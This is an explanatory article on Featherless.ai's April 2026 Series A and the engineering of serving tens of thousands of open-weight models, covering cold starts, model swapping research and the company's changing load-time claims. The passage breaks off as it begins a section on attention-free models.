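# Featherless.ai's $20 million Series A and the business of serving open AI models

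## What was announced on 30 April 2026, and what is Featherless?

Featherless.ai is a San Francisco company that runs openly available AI models on its servers and sells access to them over the internet. On 30 April 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 million from six investment funds. AMD Ventures, the venture arm of the chipmaker AMD, and Airbus Ventures, a fund tied to the aircraft maker, co-led the round. BMW i Ventures, Kickstart Ventures, Panache Ventures and Wavemaker Ventures also invested. The company had just under 30 employees and offered customers more than 30,000 models. In its announcement Featherless called itself "the neutral layer for open models", meaning a host with no allegiance to any cloud company or chipmaker, although one of its two lead investors was a chipmaker's fund.

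The deal was a Series A, which is usually a start-up's first large sale of shares to venture capital funds, after a smaller "seed" round that pays for the first product. The price of the new shares implies a value for the whole company, and the lead investors negotiate the terms and often take a seat on the board. Featherless did not publish its valuation, the percentage sold, any board seats, or how much of the $20 million each of the six funds invested. Latka's *Featherless AI*, a company profile built around an interview with the chief executive, Eugene Cheah, does not disclose the valuation either. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the funds paid a high or low price. The company was worth $100 million after the deal if the funds received 20 percent of the shares, or $200 million if they received 10 percent.

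Featherless was already using the money before the announcement. Cheah told Latka that the round had closed "sometime during December" 2025, and that the company now had slightly more server capacity than its users needed, after two years of having too little. Featherless rents most of its hardware, so a good part of any round goes on rent. Cheah said a complete top-end server costs up to $80 an hour to rent. At that rate, one server costs about $700,000 a year, and $20 million would rent 28 of them for a year if Featherless spent it on nothing else.

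Accounts of how Featherless will use the money differ slightly. Alsop (2026), in *Featherless.ai raises $20 million Series A to build the neutral foundation*, reported three uses: infrastructure around the world, a marketplace for specialised open models, and closer integration with different makes of chip. SiliconANGLE's *Featherless.ai pulls in $20M to scale serverless hosting for open-source AI models* (2026) gives the same list and specifies that the infrastructure would expand to additional regions. Featherless's own site lists four items: a bigger model library, a runtime for AI agents, lower operating costs through better software, and private installations for large companies. That list does not name the marketplace, though Featherless did promise model creators "a direct path to users". Sage and Huang (2026), writing for BMW i Ventures in *Why We Invested in Featherless.ai and the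 Future of Low-Cost AI Inference*, included the marketplace and added wider support for vision, speech and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, used mainly for search).

### What a model host does

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. An "8B" model has eight billion parameters. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers usually bill by the token. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

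That calculation is mostly multiplications that can run in parallel, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do well. The GPU has to hold the weights in its own fast memory, so the size of the file determines how much hardware a model needs. That size depends on the number format, with FP16 taking two bytes per parameter and FP8 taking one. An 8B model takes up 16 gigabytes in FP16 and 8 in FP8, while a 70B model takes up 140 or 70. The H100, a common data-centre GPU from AMD's larger rival Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A 70B model needs two H100s in FP16. It barely fits on one in FP8, at some risk to accuracy and with little room for anything else.

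It does need room for something else. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 built on a mechanism called attention, in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating old work, the server keeps two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer of the model. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token. Its size per token is

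2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that comes to 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 131 kilobytes in FP16. A conversation of 32,000 tokens then takes up 4.2 gigabytes, a quarter as much again as the weights. All users of a model can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. (RWKV, the model design on which Featherless's founders worked, has a memory of fixed size instead.)

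OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private and sell access to the models. Other developers, including Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Many people, including Featherless, call these models "open source", although a developer can release weights without releasing the training data or code. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as customer-service transcripts or Thai prose. The result is called a fine-tune, and it normally has the same structure as the original but different weights.

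Most open models and fine-tunes end up on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts them for public download. Downloading a model is free, but running it costs money. A customer can rent GPUs by the hour, and Featherless says enough hardware for a 70B model costs more than $2 an hour, or about $1,500 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. The alternative is serverless inference. The customer sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to call another, and the provider manages the servers and decides which chip runs which model and when.

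Providers have to decide what to do with a model that nobody has used for an hour. Keeping it on a GPU wastes expensive memory, but removing it means the next customer faces a cold start, a wait while the weights load again. Serverless providers have mostly avoided the problem by offering a short list of popular models. Hugging Face (2025) described the usual choice as one between cheap access to a limited set of models and an unlimited range on servers that the user must manage, and presented Featherless as offering that range at serverless prices.

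### From Recursal to Featherless

The company has three founders. Cheah was previously chief technology officer of UI-licious, a Singapore company he co-founded in 2016 to automate website testing, according to AI Engineer's *Eugene Cheah*. Wesley George, the chief operating officer, is Canadian and previously co-founded Proof Data Technology, a Toronto digital paperwork company that Daylight Automation bought in early 2022, according to BetaKit's *Canadian co-founded Featherless AI secures $20 million USD to build open-source AI*. Harrison Vanderbyl, the chief technology officer, lives in Australia and designed the software that runs the models.

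The three founders met through RWKV, an open model architecture that a volunteer community develops under the Linux Foundation. The researcher Bo Peng started the project. The press release for the round credits the founding team with creating it, but the company's history more accurately describes the three as co-leads.

Featherless says the company began in 2023, while SiliconANGLE says 2024. The business dates from 2023 and the product from 2024. The founders first traded as Recursal AI, and their Hugging Face page, *recursal*, has entries from November 2023. Recursal let customers fine-tune small RWKV models for particular tasks. Cheah told Latka that so many people did this that the team had to build a system able to serve thousands of different models, and then asked themselves why it should run only RWKV.

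Featherless opened in June 2024 as a pricing experiment on that system, under a separate name to avoid disturbing the main business. Team members posted about it in Reddit communities whose users wanted models that no other provider hosted, and Cheah said that within days it earned more than the original platform. The founders at first advertised the service as "powered by RWKV" but found that fewer visitors signed up when they did, because customers wanted to see the model they had come for and a price.

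On *Featherless AI*, a launch page on Product Hunt, where start-ups present new products, Cheah promised to eventually make every public model on Hugging Face available. Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, commented that it was "very cool". Cheah told him that Recursal and Featherless ran on the same servers and software, and still spoke of folding Featherless back into Recursal. Instead, Recursal became Featherless. The company dates the change of name to 2024, while AI Engineer, which organises conferences for AI developers, dates it to 2025. The brand was in use from June 2024, and by March 2025 investors knew the company only as Featherless, so the 2025 date can at most refer to a formality.

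That March the company announced a seed round of $5 million. Featherless listed Airbus Ventures, 500 Global, Kickstart Ventures, HF0, Panache Ventures and Oakseed Ventures among the investors. Three of them (Airbus, Kickstart and Panache) came back for the Series A, so AMD, BMW and Wavemaker were the new names in April 2026. There may have been an earlier round as well. Cheah told Latka of a "small 2 million round" for research on RWKV, before Featherless existed, and Latka dates it to 2023. It is unclear whether the $5 million includes that sum. The total raised by the end of the Series A is therefore either $25 million or $27 million. (Latka's own summary still has $2 million, which Cheah's answers further down the same page contradict.)

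Featherless's pitch changed between the two rounds. In the seed announcement, Cheah talked about customers in emerging markets who could not afford AI, and the money was to pay for research into model designs that would run on cheaper hardware. Airbus Ventures emphasised the same research and the poor performance of most models outside a few languages. A year later, the pitch focused on independence from a handful of AI laboratories, from a single chipmaker and, for European customers, from foreign jurisdictions. Research on RWKV continued, but it was now presented as a credential of the team rather than the purpose of the funding.

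In between, on 12 June 2025, Hugging Face made Featherless one of the "inference providers" on its site, a partnership that gave the company most of its visibility. A visitor to a model's page can see which companies run that model and send it a request from there. If the customer uses a Featherless key, the request goes straight to Featherless and counts against their account there. Otherwise Hugging Face routes the request and charges the customer the provider's standard rate without a markup. Featherless is one of eight or ten providers listed for a popular model, but often the only one for an obscure fine-tune. Cheah told Latka that the company's strategy against competition is to leave the ten most popular models to others.

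### The catalogue

Featherless advertises its number of models more than any other figure, and the number has grown at every count. At launch Cheah gave it as more than 450, which took up over 9 terabytes of storage, or about 20 gigabytes each. Featherless' *Model Support Summary + new this week* (2024) gives an exact count of 1,922. The seed announcement gave more than 4,000, and Featherless (2025) claimed 6,700 on the day it joined Hugging Face, more than any other provider there. In November 2026 the company's home page advertised 40,000, but Featherless' *Open Claw*, a documentation page last edited on 6 November, gives 50,000. The lower number has more support, because AI Engineer also gives it for August.

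| Date | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (launch) | 450+ | Product Hunt |
| 2 August 2024 | 1,922 | Featherless |
| March 2025 | 4,000+ | Airbus Ventures |
| June 2025 | 6,700+ | Featherless |
| April 2026 | 30,000+ | Featherless |
| August 2026 | 40,000+ | AI Engineer |
| November 2026 | 40,000+ or 50,000+ | Featherless, Featherless |

Many of the thirty thousand models are variants of the same underlying models. In August 2024, the 1,922 models then available belonged to only 12 "architectures", an average of 160 each, and nearly all were fine-tunes. The company used "architecture" narrowly, to mean one structure at one size, such as Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Nemo 12B. Featherless explained at the time that the 7B and 8B sizes had more fine-tunes than the 70B ones because small models cost less to fine-tune, and that older models had more because they had been out longer. Once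 the engineers had made one architecture work, they could add every fine-tune of it with little extra effort.

The short list of models that Featherless recommended for agents in November 2026 shows the same pattern. Two of the seven entries for its token-billed plans are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, altered by two different people to make it less restrictive. A breakdown of all 40,000 models would be better evidence, but the proportion of fine-tunes is unlikely to have fallen much, since most models on Hugging Face are fine-tunes.

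Since 2025, much of the growth has also been automatic, because Featherless adds any public Hugging Face model with at least 100 downloads. The total therefore depends largely on what other people upload and how many architectures the software supports. It counts the models customers can request, most of which may sit on disk for weeks between requests.

The catalogue is small compared with the company's goal, set in June 2025, of serving all public models on Hugging Face by the end of 2026. In *How small can we go?*, an interview some months after the round, Cheah told Stan that Hugging Face held about three million models, many of them experiments and unfinished work. Forty thousand models is 1.3 percent of that, and even 50,000 would be only 1.7 percent with a few weeks left before the deadline. Featherless's documentation still has a line about launching "next month" as the default and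 exclusive provider for 99 percent of Hugging Face. The page has an edit date of September 2026, but it also includes a ranking of a Featherless agent against Claude 4 and GPT-4o, models from 2024 and 2025, so the line is probably left over from an earlier version.

### April's plans by December 2026

The agent runtime is the furthest along of the plans, and it launched before the announcement. An agent is a program that lets a model act over many steps, such as browsing the web, running code and saving files. Tarre (2026), in *Featherless launches Managed OpenClaw for agentic AI*, reported the launch on 18 March, six weeks before the company put "shipping the open agent runtime" on its roadmap. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent developed outside Featherless. As Featherless explained in *Open-Source AI Agents Now Have a Home*, it charges a flat monthly fee to run OpenClaw in an isolated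 environment from a partner, Daytona, with permanent storage and access to the model catalogue. Featherless has since added two more agents, Hermes Agent and NemoClaw, which is OpenClaw inside a security layer from Nvidia. By November, the standard plan for developers included one agent environment.

The announcement describes this as "an open-source agent runtime", which overstates how open it is. The agents it runs are open source, so a customer can take OpenClaw elsewhere, but the hosting around them is an ordinary commercial service.

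Featherless has also made progress on wider hardware support. At the launch in 2024, Cheah said that the company avoided H100s because cheaper GPUs gave better value. In November 2026 it offered business customers dedicated H100, B200 and B300 chips from Nvidia and the MI325 from AMD. Cheah also told Stan that Featherless was running GLM 5.2, a large open model, natively on AMD hardware for private customers. This is good evidence that one model runs on AMD chips, but weaker evidence for the "full" AMD support in the roadmap, which would have to cover the many architectures in the catalogue. The visible part of the promise to large companies is the same plan for business customers, which includes dedicated machines, annual contracts and help from the company's engineers.

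There is less evidence of expansion into new regions. In April the company had servers in the United States and the European Union. Cheah told Latka that it rented mainly in North America and was buying more capacity in Europe for customers who wanted their data to stay there, which is growth within those two regions. The company's website now claims 19 "countries of operation" and more than 60 cities, but the company has 30 employees and two server regions, so these can hardly be data centre locations. The count could include countries where someone works from home.

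It is also hard to credit the Series A with vision, speech and embeddings. Featherless promised all three with the seed money in March 2025, and the company already described its catalogue as covering language, vision and audio when Sage and Huang listed the three features again as plans.

The marketplace for specialised models mentioned in the press release appears not to have opened. The site has another marketplace that is easy to confuse with it, but that one offers agents. According to the documentation of 6 November, customers click "Browse Marketplace" and choose to launch OpenClaw, Hermes Agent or NemoClaw. The home page that month had subscription plans and a search box for models, but no model marketplace. The closest equivalent is Featherless' *Sponsorship Program*, which gives independent developers free computing time and hosting for models they have trained. However, it began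 as a pilot for three to five projects, and nobody buys or sells anything in it.

It is also unclear what would count as opening a marketplace. Featherless already lists tens of thousands of specialised models and lets customers run them, so a marketplace would need to add something, most obviously a way for people who make fine-tunes to earn money when others use them. The company did not say in April whether it planned to offer this.

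## How can one service offer tens of thousands of models?

The simplest way to serve 40,000 models would be to keep each one loaded on its own GPU. At $2.59 an hour, the rate Featherless charges for a GPU, this would cost about $76 million a month. In April 2026, the company's revenue was less than half a million dollars a month. The actual cost would probably be higher than $76 million, because the largest models in the catalogue each need a whole server of GPUs.

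Nearly all of those GPUs would be idle. Cheah told Latka that fewer than 100 popular models account for half of the company's workload. The catalogue had 30,000 models at the time, so a popular model got on average about 300 times as much use as one of the others.

The models therefore have to share GPUs. Cheah said that offering 100,000 models would take "a few thousand GPUs", with models loaded on demand. Featherless probably has far fewer than that today. Two thousand GPUs would cost $3.8 million a month at the retail rate, and monthly revenue of $500,000 would pay for about 260. The company presumably rents GPUs for less than it charges, and it has the Series A to spend, so a fleet in the hundreds is a reasonable guess. If it has 300 GPUs and half of them serve the unpopular models, each of those models gets about seven minutes of GPU time a day on average.

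AMD's *Powering Open-Model Inference at Scale with TensorWave and Featherless AI* (2026), the abstract of a July session, describes Featherless as serving "hundreds of models" on TensorWave, a cloud built on AMD chips. Featherless has other suppliers too, but hundreds is a more realistic estimate of how many models one of its clusters handles than tens of thousands.

One of the founders, posting as pico_creator, gave the fullest account of the design in *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News at the launch in 2024. All the models sit on a fast storage cluster, and each GPU server runs one model at a time. When a request arrives for a model that no server is running, the system picks a server and streams the weights from storage straight into its GPU. The router sends later requests for that model to the same server. If too many arrive, the system assigns more servers to the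 model, and when demand falls, it frees servers to load other models.

Sending one model's requests to the same GPU saves money because the GPU can process them as a batch. To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one reading can serve dozens of conversations at once. Thirty people using the same model cost little more to serve than one person, but thirty people using thirty different fine-tunes may need thirty GPUs. *Engine-Agnostic Model Hot-Swapping for Cost-Effective LLM Inference* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) also notes that sporadic requests keep batches small and costs high. Fast swapping keeps GPUs from sitting idle, but it can't help when a GPU is busy serving only one person. Featherless limits that cost by capping how many requests each customer can run at once.

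### What happens in a cold start

Sharing also means that someone has to wait while a model loads. Such waits are normal for rarely used software. *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) cites a public record of ordinary programs on Microsoft's serverless platform. Assuming each program stayed loaded for five minutes after use, about a quarter of them still had a cold start, meaning they had to load before running, more than 60 percent of the time.

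In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, and the memory maker SK hynix timed the stages of a cold start for language models in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*. They used vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine (the program that runs a model on a GPU). The cold start took 74.3 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on a server that had never run it.

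| Stage | Seconds | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | 7.5 | Launches the engine's front end and imports its software libraries |
| Engine setup | 17.2 | Launches a second process, imports the libraries again, prepares the GPU and identifies the model's structure |
| Loading weights | 6.9 | Copies 15 gigabytes from disk to main memory and on to the GPU |
| Compilation | 24.4 | Turns the model's Python code into GPU instructions, merging steps where possible |
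| Memory profiling | 12.6 | Runs the model on dummy text to find how much memory is left for the KV cache |
| Graph capture and first token | 5.7 | Records the GPU's instructions for one step, so that it can replay them quickly, and answers |

Loading the weights took only 9 percent of the time. Much of the rest was spent repeating work. Identifying the model's structure took about ten seconds and produced the same 748 bytes on every server. The compiled code took up 34 megabytes, and a server that already had it saved 27 seconds.

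Kim and colleagues built a system called CAIRN to avoid the repetition. The first server to start a model puts its weights, compiled code and other results into a memory pool that all the servers can read. Each server also keeps a half-started engine waiting, which has finished every step that doesn't depend on the choice of model. For the 7B model, the waiting engine alone cut cold-start time by 24 percent, the pool alone by 53 percent, and both together by 78 percent. Across six models of 1B to 14B, cold starts fell from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. In an hour of simulated customer traffic, the median wait for a first token fell from 32.5 seconds to 11.8 seconds.

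The test bed was small, with two virtual machines on one computer acting as the servers. Each had a single Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The shared pool was 96 gigabytes of ordinary memory, used in place of CXL, a newer connection that lets several servers address the same memory. The pool could hold the weights of six 7B models in FP16. The timings also apply only when another server has already started the same model, which is least likely for an obscure fine-tune.

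Startup is no faster on data-centre hardware. Stoyanov and colleagues measured 87 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with vLLM, and 124 seconds with Nvidia's engine, TensorRT-LLM. Nvidia reports 146 to 208 seconds for models of 7B to 11B when nothing is already running. An engine can start faster by skipping the compilation and graph capture. Ollama, a program popular with people who run models on their own computers, does this, but Stoyanov and colleagues note that it then handles much less work than vLLM.

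Whether unpopular models are worth hosting depends on these waits. If a customer uses a fine-tune for one minute and then leaves, a 74-second start means the GPU spends more time starting up than running the model. A five-second start adds only 8 percent to the GPU time.

### How researchers have shortened the wait

Early work concentrated on the weights, which in 2024 were slow to load. Fu and colleagues found that loading Llama 2 70B onto eight GPUs with PyTorch, the standard software library, took 84 seconds even from a local disk. Fetching it from remote storage added at least 26 seconds. Their system, ServerlessLLM, keeps models on the GPU servers' own disks and in their main memory, in a file format that the server can read straight through in large chunks. This made loading 3.6 to 8.2 times faster.

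Where possible, ServerlessLLM also runs each model on a server that already holds its weights. If another model is using that server, the system can move that model's conversation to a different server. It sends only the text so far and rebuilds the KV cache there, because the cache is much bigger than the text. ServerlessLLM cut delays by a factor of 10 to 200 compared with general-purpose serverless systems.

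Loading was such a small part of Kim and colleagues' 74 seconds partly because they started from ServerlessLLM, and partly because vLLM has since added the compilation stage, which is now the longest. *Tangram* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that loading accounted for up to 72 percent of the wait, but Zhu and colleagues had first removed most of the setup by saving and restoring prepared engines. Once an engineer solves either loading or setup, the other becomes the bottleneck. For large models that will usually be loading the weights, since loading time grows with model size and setup time hardly does.

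Tangram leaves weights in GPU memory after a model has stopped. When a new model needs space, the system evicts only as much as it must, one block of numbers at a time, and where possible keeps the blocks likely to be used again. It also allocates memory to the KV cache as conversations grow, whereas most engines claim nearly all the free memory at the start. Loading became up to 6.2 times faster, and the wait for the first token fell by 23 to 55 percent. But the gain depends on the same models being requested again soon. When Zhu and colleagues used large batches and never requested the same model twice in a row, Tangram did no better than the system it was built on.

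Another approach is to load models before requests arrive. Lou, Qi and colleagues (2026) observed in *WarmServe* that demand for a language model follows a daily pattern, and predicted its peaks in five-minute windows with an average error of 7.3 percent. WarmServe puts the weights of several models that it expects to need on one spare GPU. When one of them gets a burst of requests, the system gives it the whole GPU and discards the others. Llama 2 7B took 25.3 seconds to produce its first token when its weights were in main memory and 0.32 seconds when they were already on the GPU, compared with 0.05 seconds for a model that was already running. For the 70B version, having the weights on the GPU cut the time from 40.3 seconds to 0.67.

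Prewarming works well for popular models. Lou and colleagues tested it with four of them, using 16 GPUs and traffic based on a Microsoft service. It probably wouldn't work for a fine-tune that someone uses twice a week, since there is no daily pattern to learn. But it could still help Featherless with the hundred or so models that make up half of its workload.

Several models can also run on the same GPUs at the same time, or take turns at short intervals. MuxServe and Alibaba's Aegaeon pool GPUs in this way. A model already in the pool has no cold start, but the models share memory, which leaves less for each one's KV cache. Lou and colleagues, who developed WarmServe, compared it with MuxServe and found little difference under light traffic. Under heavier traffic, the slowest 1 percent of requests waited up to 134 times as long with MuxServe, though the test used Lou and colleagues' own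 rewrite of MuxServe for a newer version of vLLM. Pooling suits a few dozen models in steady use better than thousands in occasional use, because every model in the pool occupies memory even when nobody is using it.

The approach closest to the one Featherless describes is to set up an engine once and then swap it in and out of GPU memory. SwapServeLLM, built by Stoyanov and colleagues, starts an engine for every model in advance, copies all of the GPU's memory into main memory, and pauses the engine. When a request arrives, it copies everything back and the engine resumes where it stopped. Restoring an engine this way was 18 to 31 times faster than a cold start with vLLM.

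Main memory limits how many snapshots a server can hold. According to Fu and colleagues, a large GPU server can have up to 4 terabytes, which is enough for at most 500 snapshots of 8 gigabytes each. A catalogue of 40,000 models would need 80 such servers just to hold the snapshots, and more if many of the models were large.

vLLM now has a similar feature of its own. In the "sleep mode" that vLLM (2025) introduced, the engine stays set up while its weights leave the GPU. The engine either moves them to main memory or discards them altogether, to be loaded again later. Waking is 18 to 200 times faster than a full reload. Snowflake's *Semi-Persistence*, a post by engineers at the data company Snowflake, reports a faster version. For models that fit on one GPU, putting the model to sleep and waking it again took between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, against 1.2 to 13.5 with vLLM's second option. Models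 with around a trillion parameters took over 13 minutes to start from nothing and 33 seconds to restore.

None of these tests came near the number of models per GPU that Featherless must handle. The largest catalogue, in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, had 160 models on 64 GPUs, or 2.5 per GPU. If Featherless had 300 GPUs, it would have more than 100 models per GPU. At that ratio, the system can't keep most models near a GPU, so the speed of the storage behind the servers matters much more.

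### What Featherless accepts

Featherless makes its task easier by being selective about the form a model comes in. Featherless' *Models & Model Compatibility*, the documentation page with the current rules, sets five conditions for a model on Hugging Face:

- It has a model card, the description page that accompanies the files.
- It comes with its full weights.
- The weights are in safetensors format.
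- The numbers are in FP16.
- Every tensor has the same shape as in one of the base models that Featherless supports.

Featherless can add a model with fewer than the 100 downloads needed for automatic admission if a customer requests it by email or on its Discord server. Business customers can add up to ten of their own private models, each with no more than 72 billion parameters.

The second condition rules out LoRA adapters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of corrections while leaving the original weights unchanged. Doubleword's *Behind the Stack, Ep 3*, a post from another inference company, describes adapters for an 8B model that are under 100 megabytes and load onto a GPU in less than 70 milliseconds. The model's full weights are 80 times as big, even in FP8. Customers using different adapters can also share one copy of the base model and one batch, so serving thirty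 people with thirty adapters costs less than serving them with thirty full fine-tunes.

Featherless gives up a lot by excluding adapters, but loading full weights lets it serve a wider range of models. Many of the models its first customers wanted were merges, made by averaging or splicing several fine-tunes, and an adapter, which is a small correction to a known base model, can't reproduce most of them. Anyone who has trained an adapter can merge it into the base model and upload the result as full weights, so the rule permanently excludes few models. It also means Featherless needs only one way to load models.

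Safetensors files hold plain arrays of numbers with an index at the front. A server can copy them almost directly into a GPU, while PyTorch's older "pickle" format has to be unpacked first, which can run hidden code. The rules also exclude GGUF, the usual format for compressed models on home computers.

Featherless then converts most models from FP16 to FP8 to halve their size. Models under 5 billion parameters stay in FP16, and some Kimi models run in a four-bit format that their developer trained them for. It isn't clear when the conversion happens, because Featherless's rules describe it "as part of model boot" in one place and as happening before loading in another. If a server converts the weights each time it starts a model, it has to read twice as much from storage as it would if they had been converted in advance.

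The last condition best explains the catalogue's size. A tensor is a block of numbers, and its shape is its dimensions, such as 4,096 by 14,336. Most fine-tunes keep the original shapes. The most common exception is a fine-tune that adds tokens to the vocabulary, which lengthens the embedding table (one row of numbers per token). Featherless gives this as its example of a change it doesn't accept.

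In November 2026 the documentation listed about 225 classes of model, from a text-to-speech model with 82 million parameters to Kimi 3 with 2.8 trillion. A catalogue of 40,000 to 50,000 models works out at 180 to 220 per class, slightly more than the 160 of August 2024. This supports the view that fine-tunes still make up most of the catalogue. The list grew by about 20 classes between August and November, or roughly seven a month, even though the engineers dropped a few, including Mixtral 8x22B. (In the August version, Featherless still put the catalogue at "over 4,000" models, a number from March 2025, which is a reason to be cautious about the documentation's counts.)

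### Why the shapes probably have to match

Featherless has never explained in detail how its engine works, so this explanation is an inference from its rules and published research. The most likely reason for the rule about shapes is that it lets Featherless change the weights inside an engine that is already set up.

Kim and colleagues provide the main support for this. Compilation, memory profiling and graph capture depend on the shapes of a model's tensors and their addresses in GPU memory, but not on the values in them, so CAIRN can load weights while the rest of the setup is still running. For the same reason, two fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B need the same setup. A server that has just run one could overwrite its weights with the other's, at the same addresses, and keep the compiled code, the memory plan and the recorded graphs. It would also have to clear the KV cache and swap a few small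 files, such as the one that splits text into tokens.

If this is right, Featherless has to do the slow part of a cold start once for each of 225 classes rather than once for each of 40,000 models. Kim and colleagues needed 34 megabytes to store the compiled code for a 7B model. At that size, the code for all 225 classes would take up less than 8 gigabytes. The largest models may need more, and each type of GPU needs its own version, but the code would still take up very little space compared with the weights.

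Featherless's own history also provides some support for this. At the launch, pico_creator wrote that the team had to rewrite a lot of code to make each architecture load quickly, which is why the service began with only Llama and RWKV. Just running the models would not have required this, since standard engines could already run Mistral and most others. Cheah's figure of five to ten seconds for a typical model is also lower than the 16 seconds that CAIRN, which starts a new engine for every model and discards it afterwards, still needed for a 7B model. Better hardware will account for part of the difference, but reusing the engine would be the obvious way to save the rest.

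The rule could have other explanations. It could just be an easy way to check that a model will run, which a company that adds thousands of models automatically would need anyway. Featherless might also start models quickly by skipping optimisations, as Ollama does. It promises only that every model will produce more than ten tokens a second, a speed slow enough to reach without them. More than one explanation may be true, and a rule introduced for one reason may have proved useful for another.

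Overwriting weights also works only between models of the same class. A free server that has been running Llama 8B needs a different engine to serve Qwen 32B. Featherless could keep several engines asleep on each server, or reserve some servers for each of the common classes. A fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B would then usually start faster than a fine-tune of a model with a rare architecture, even if both were equally obscure.

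### How fast is it really?

Featherless has given at least four different figures for how fast it loads a model, and they follow no consistent trend. On Product Hunt in 2024, Cheah said the system could swap models "in sub-seconds". In the announcement of its seed round in 2025, Featherless put the time at under five seconds, against 30 minutes for the usual method. Three months later, when it joined Hugging Face, it claimed that cold starts averaged under 250 milliseconds. In April 2026, Cheah told Latka that loading took five to ten seconds, at least 20 times the average claimed ten months earlier, and up to 30 seconds for especially large models.

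The earliest source for the "five seconds" loading time that people quoted in 2026 is Featherless's seed announcement, which Parsers VC, a database of investment news, dates to 18 March 2025. The Series A announcement can't be the source, because it gives no loading time. Featherless has since edited the seed announcement, which now mentions the Series A, so the sentence about five seconds could be a later addition. But the claim of 4,000 models next to it dates from March 2025, which suggests that the passage is original. Cheah later repeated the figure in an interview, as the best case of a range.

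Loading a model's weights takes at least as long as their size divided by the speed of the slowest connection on the way, so we can check which of the figures are possible. Fu and colleagues give a speed of 512 gigabytes a second between main memory and the GPUs in a modern eight-GPU server, or roughly 60 for each GPU. They put a fast ordinary network at 5 gigabytes a second. The disk that Kim and colleagues used reached 4.9 gigabytes a second.

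| Where the weights are | Gigabytes per second | 8B model in FP8 (8 GB) | 70B model in FP8 (70 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the same server | about 60 | 0.13 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One local disk | 4.9 | 1.6 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Storage on a fast ordinary network | 5 | 1.6 seconds | 14 seconds |

An array of disks can be much faster than one disk. Fu and colleagues give a speed of about 60 gigabytes a second for a whole server, which would match main memory as long as only one GPU was loading. But local disks can't hold the catalogue either. At launch the average model took up 20 gigabytes, and at that size 40,000 models need 800 terabytes. The large server that Fu and colleagues use as an example can store 64 terabytes on its fast disks, or 3,200 models. The rest have to come over the network, which explains why pico_creator listed a provider with "crazy networking speed"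 among the requirements.

The 2024 claim was plausible for small models. An 8B model can cross a 100-gigabit network, which carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, in 0.64 seconds. The claim was not plausible for the 72B models that Featherless also offered at the time unless their weights were already in the server's memory, because loading one over the network within a second would have taken nearly six such connections at once. The founders were also inconsistent about the speed. In the Hacker News post, pico_creator wrote of swapping models "in seconds" and, a few lines later, of "subseconds".

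The 250-millisecond figure from June 2025 is the hardest to believe as it stands. A GPU can receive 15 gigabytes from main memory in that time, so a small model in FP8 could load that quickly if its engine was already set up. Snowflake's results show that such speeds are possible. But the catalogue then had 6,700 models, which even at 10 gigabytes each would have filled the main memory of 17 very large servers. More likely, the average included requests for popular models, which rarely have to load from disk, or the measurement covered only the last step of copying weights into the GPU. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to the wait for a model that nobody has used for a week.

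Cheah's 2026 figures are the most believable, though they are also the least impressive. Five to ten seconds is enough to fetch an 8B model over a network and prepare an existing engine, and at 12.5 gigabytes a second it would be enough for a 70B model too. Thirty seconds for the largest models is more ambitious. GLM 5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would take about 13 seconds to load from a fast array of local disks, but a minute over a 100-gigabit network. Snowflake needed 33 seconds for models in that range, so Featherless's figure would roughly match the best that other engineers have published.

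The comparison with 30 minutes is misleading. No measurement for a model of ordinary size comes close to that. Kim and colleagues measured 57 to 85 seconds, and NVIDIA's slowest result was three and a half minutes. Even Snowflake's trillion-parameter models started in about 15 minutes. Thirty minutes is realistic only if it includes renting a machine, installing the software and downloading the model. A 70B model in FP16 takes 19 minutes to download at one gigabit a second. Featherless has done all of this in advance, so its five-second figure excludes most of the work counted in the 30 minutes. Compared with an ordinary cold start of 74 seconds, five to ten seconds is 7 to 15 times faster. That is a big difference for a business like this one, but far less than the 360 times that the announcement implies.

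The swapping system is also less of an advantage than it was. In 2024 pico_creator wrote that Hugging Face and Together AI, another inference company, had tried to build such a system and failed. Since then, vLLM has added sleep mode, ServerlessLLM and SwapServeLLM have become available as free software, and Snowflake has announced an open-source release of its own. A competitor could now assemble much of the swapping system from published parts. It would still have to support a couple of hundred model classes, build the storage, and find enough customers for unpopular models to keep the GPUs busy.

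Subscribers can check some of this by picking a hundred models at random from the catalogue, sending each a short request, and sending it again as soon as the first answer arrives. The difference between the two waits is roughly the cold start, and the number of failures would show how much of the catalogue works. The test can't show whether a slow answer came from loading the weights or from waiting for a free GPU. Outsiders also can't see how many GPUs the company has, how many models are loaded at a given moment, or whether the engine really stays in place when the weights change. Featherless hasn't published the most useful number, the share of requests for models that aren't already loaded, which determines both how long customers wait and how much GPU time the company loses to loading.

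## Can models without attention make serving cheaper?

Fast loading cuts the time GPUs spend idle. The founders' research is instead about the memory each conversation needs once a model is running. In the Series A announcement, Featherless said its approach to cutting costs was "informed by deep research" and cited RWKV, the model design that replaces attention with a fixed-size memory.

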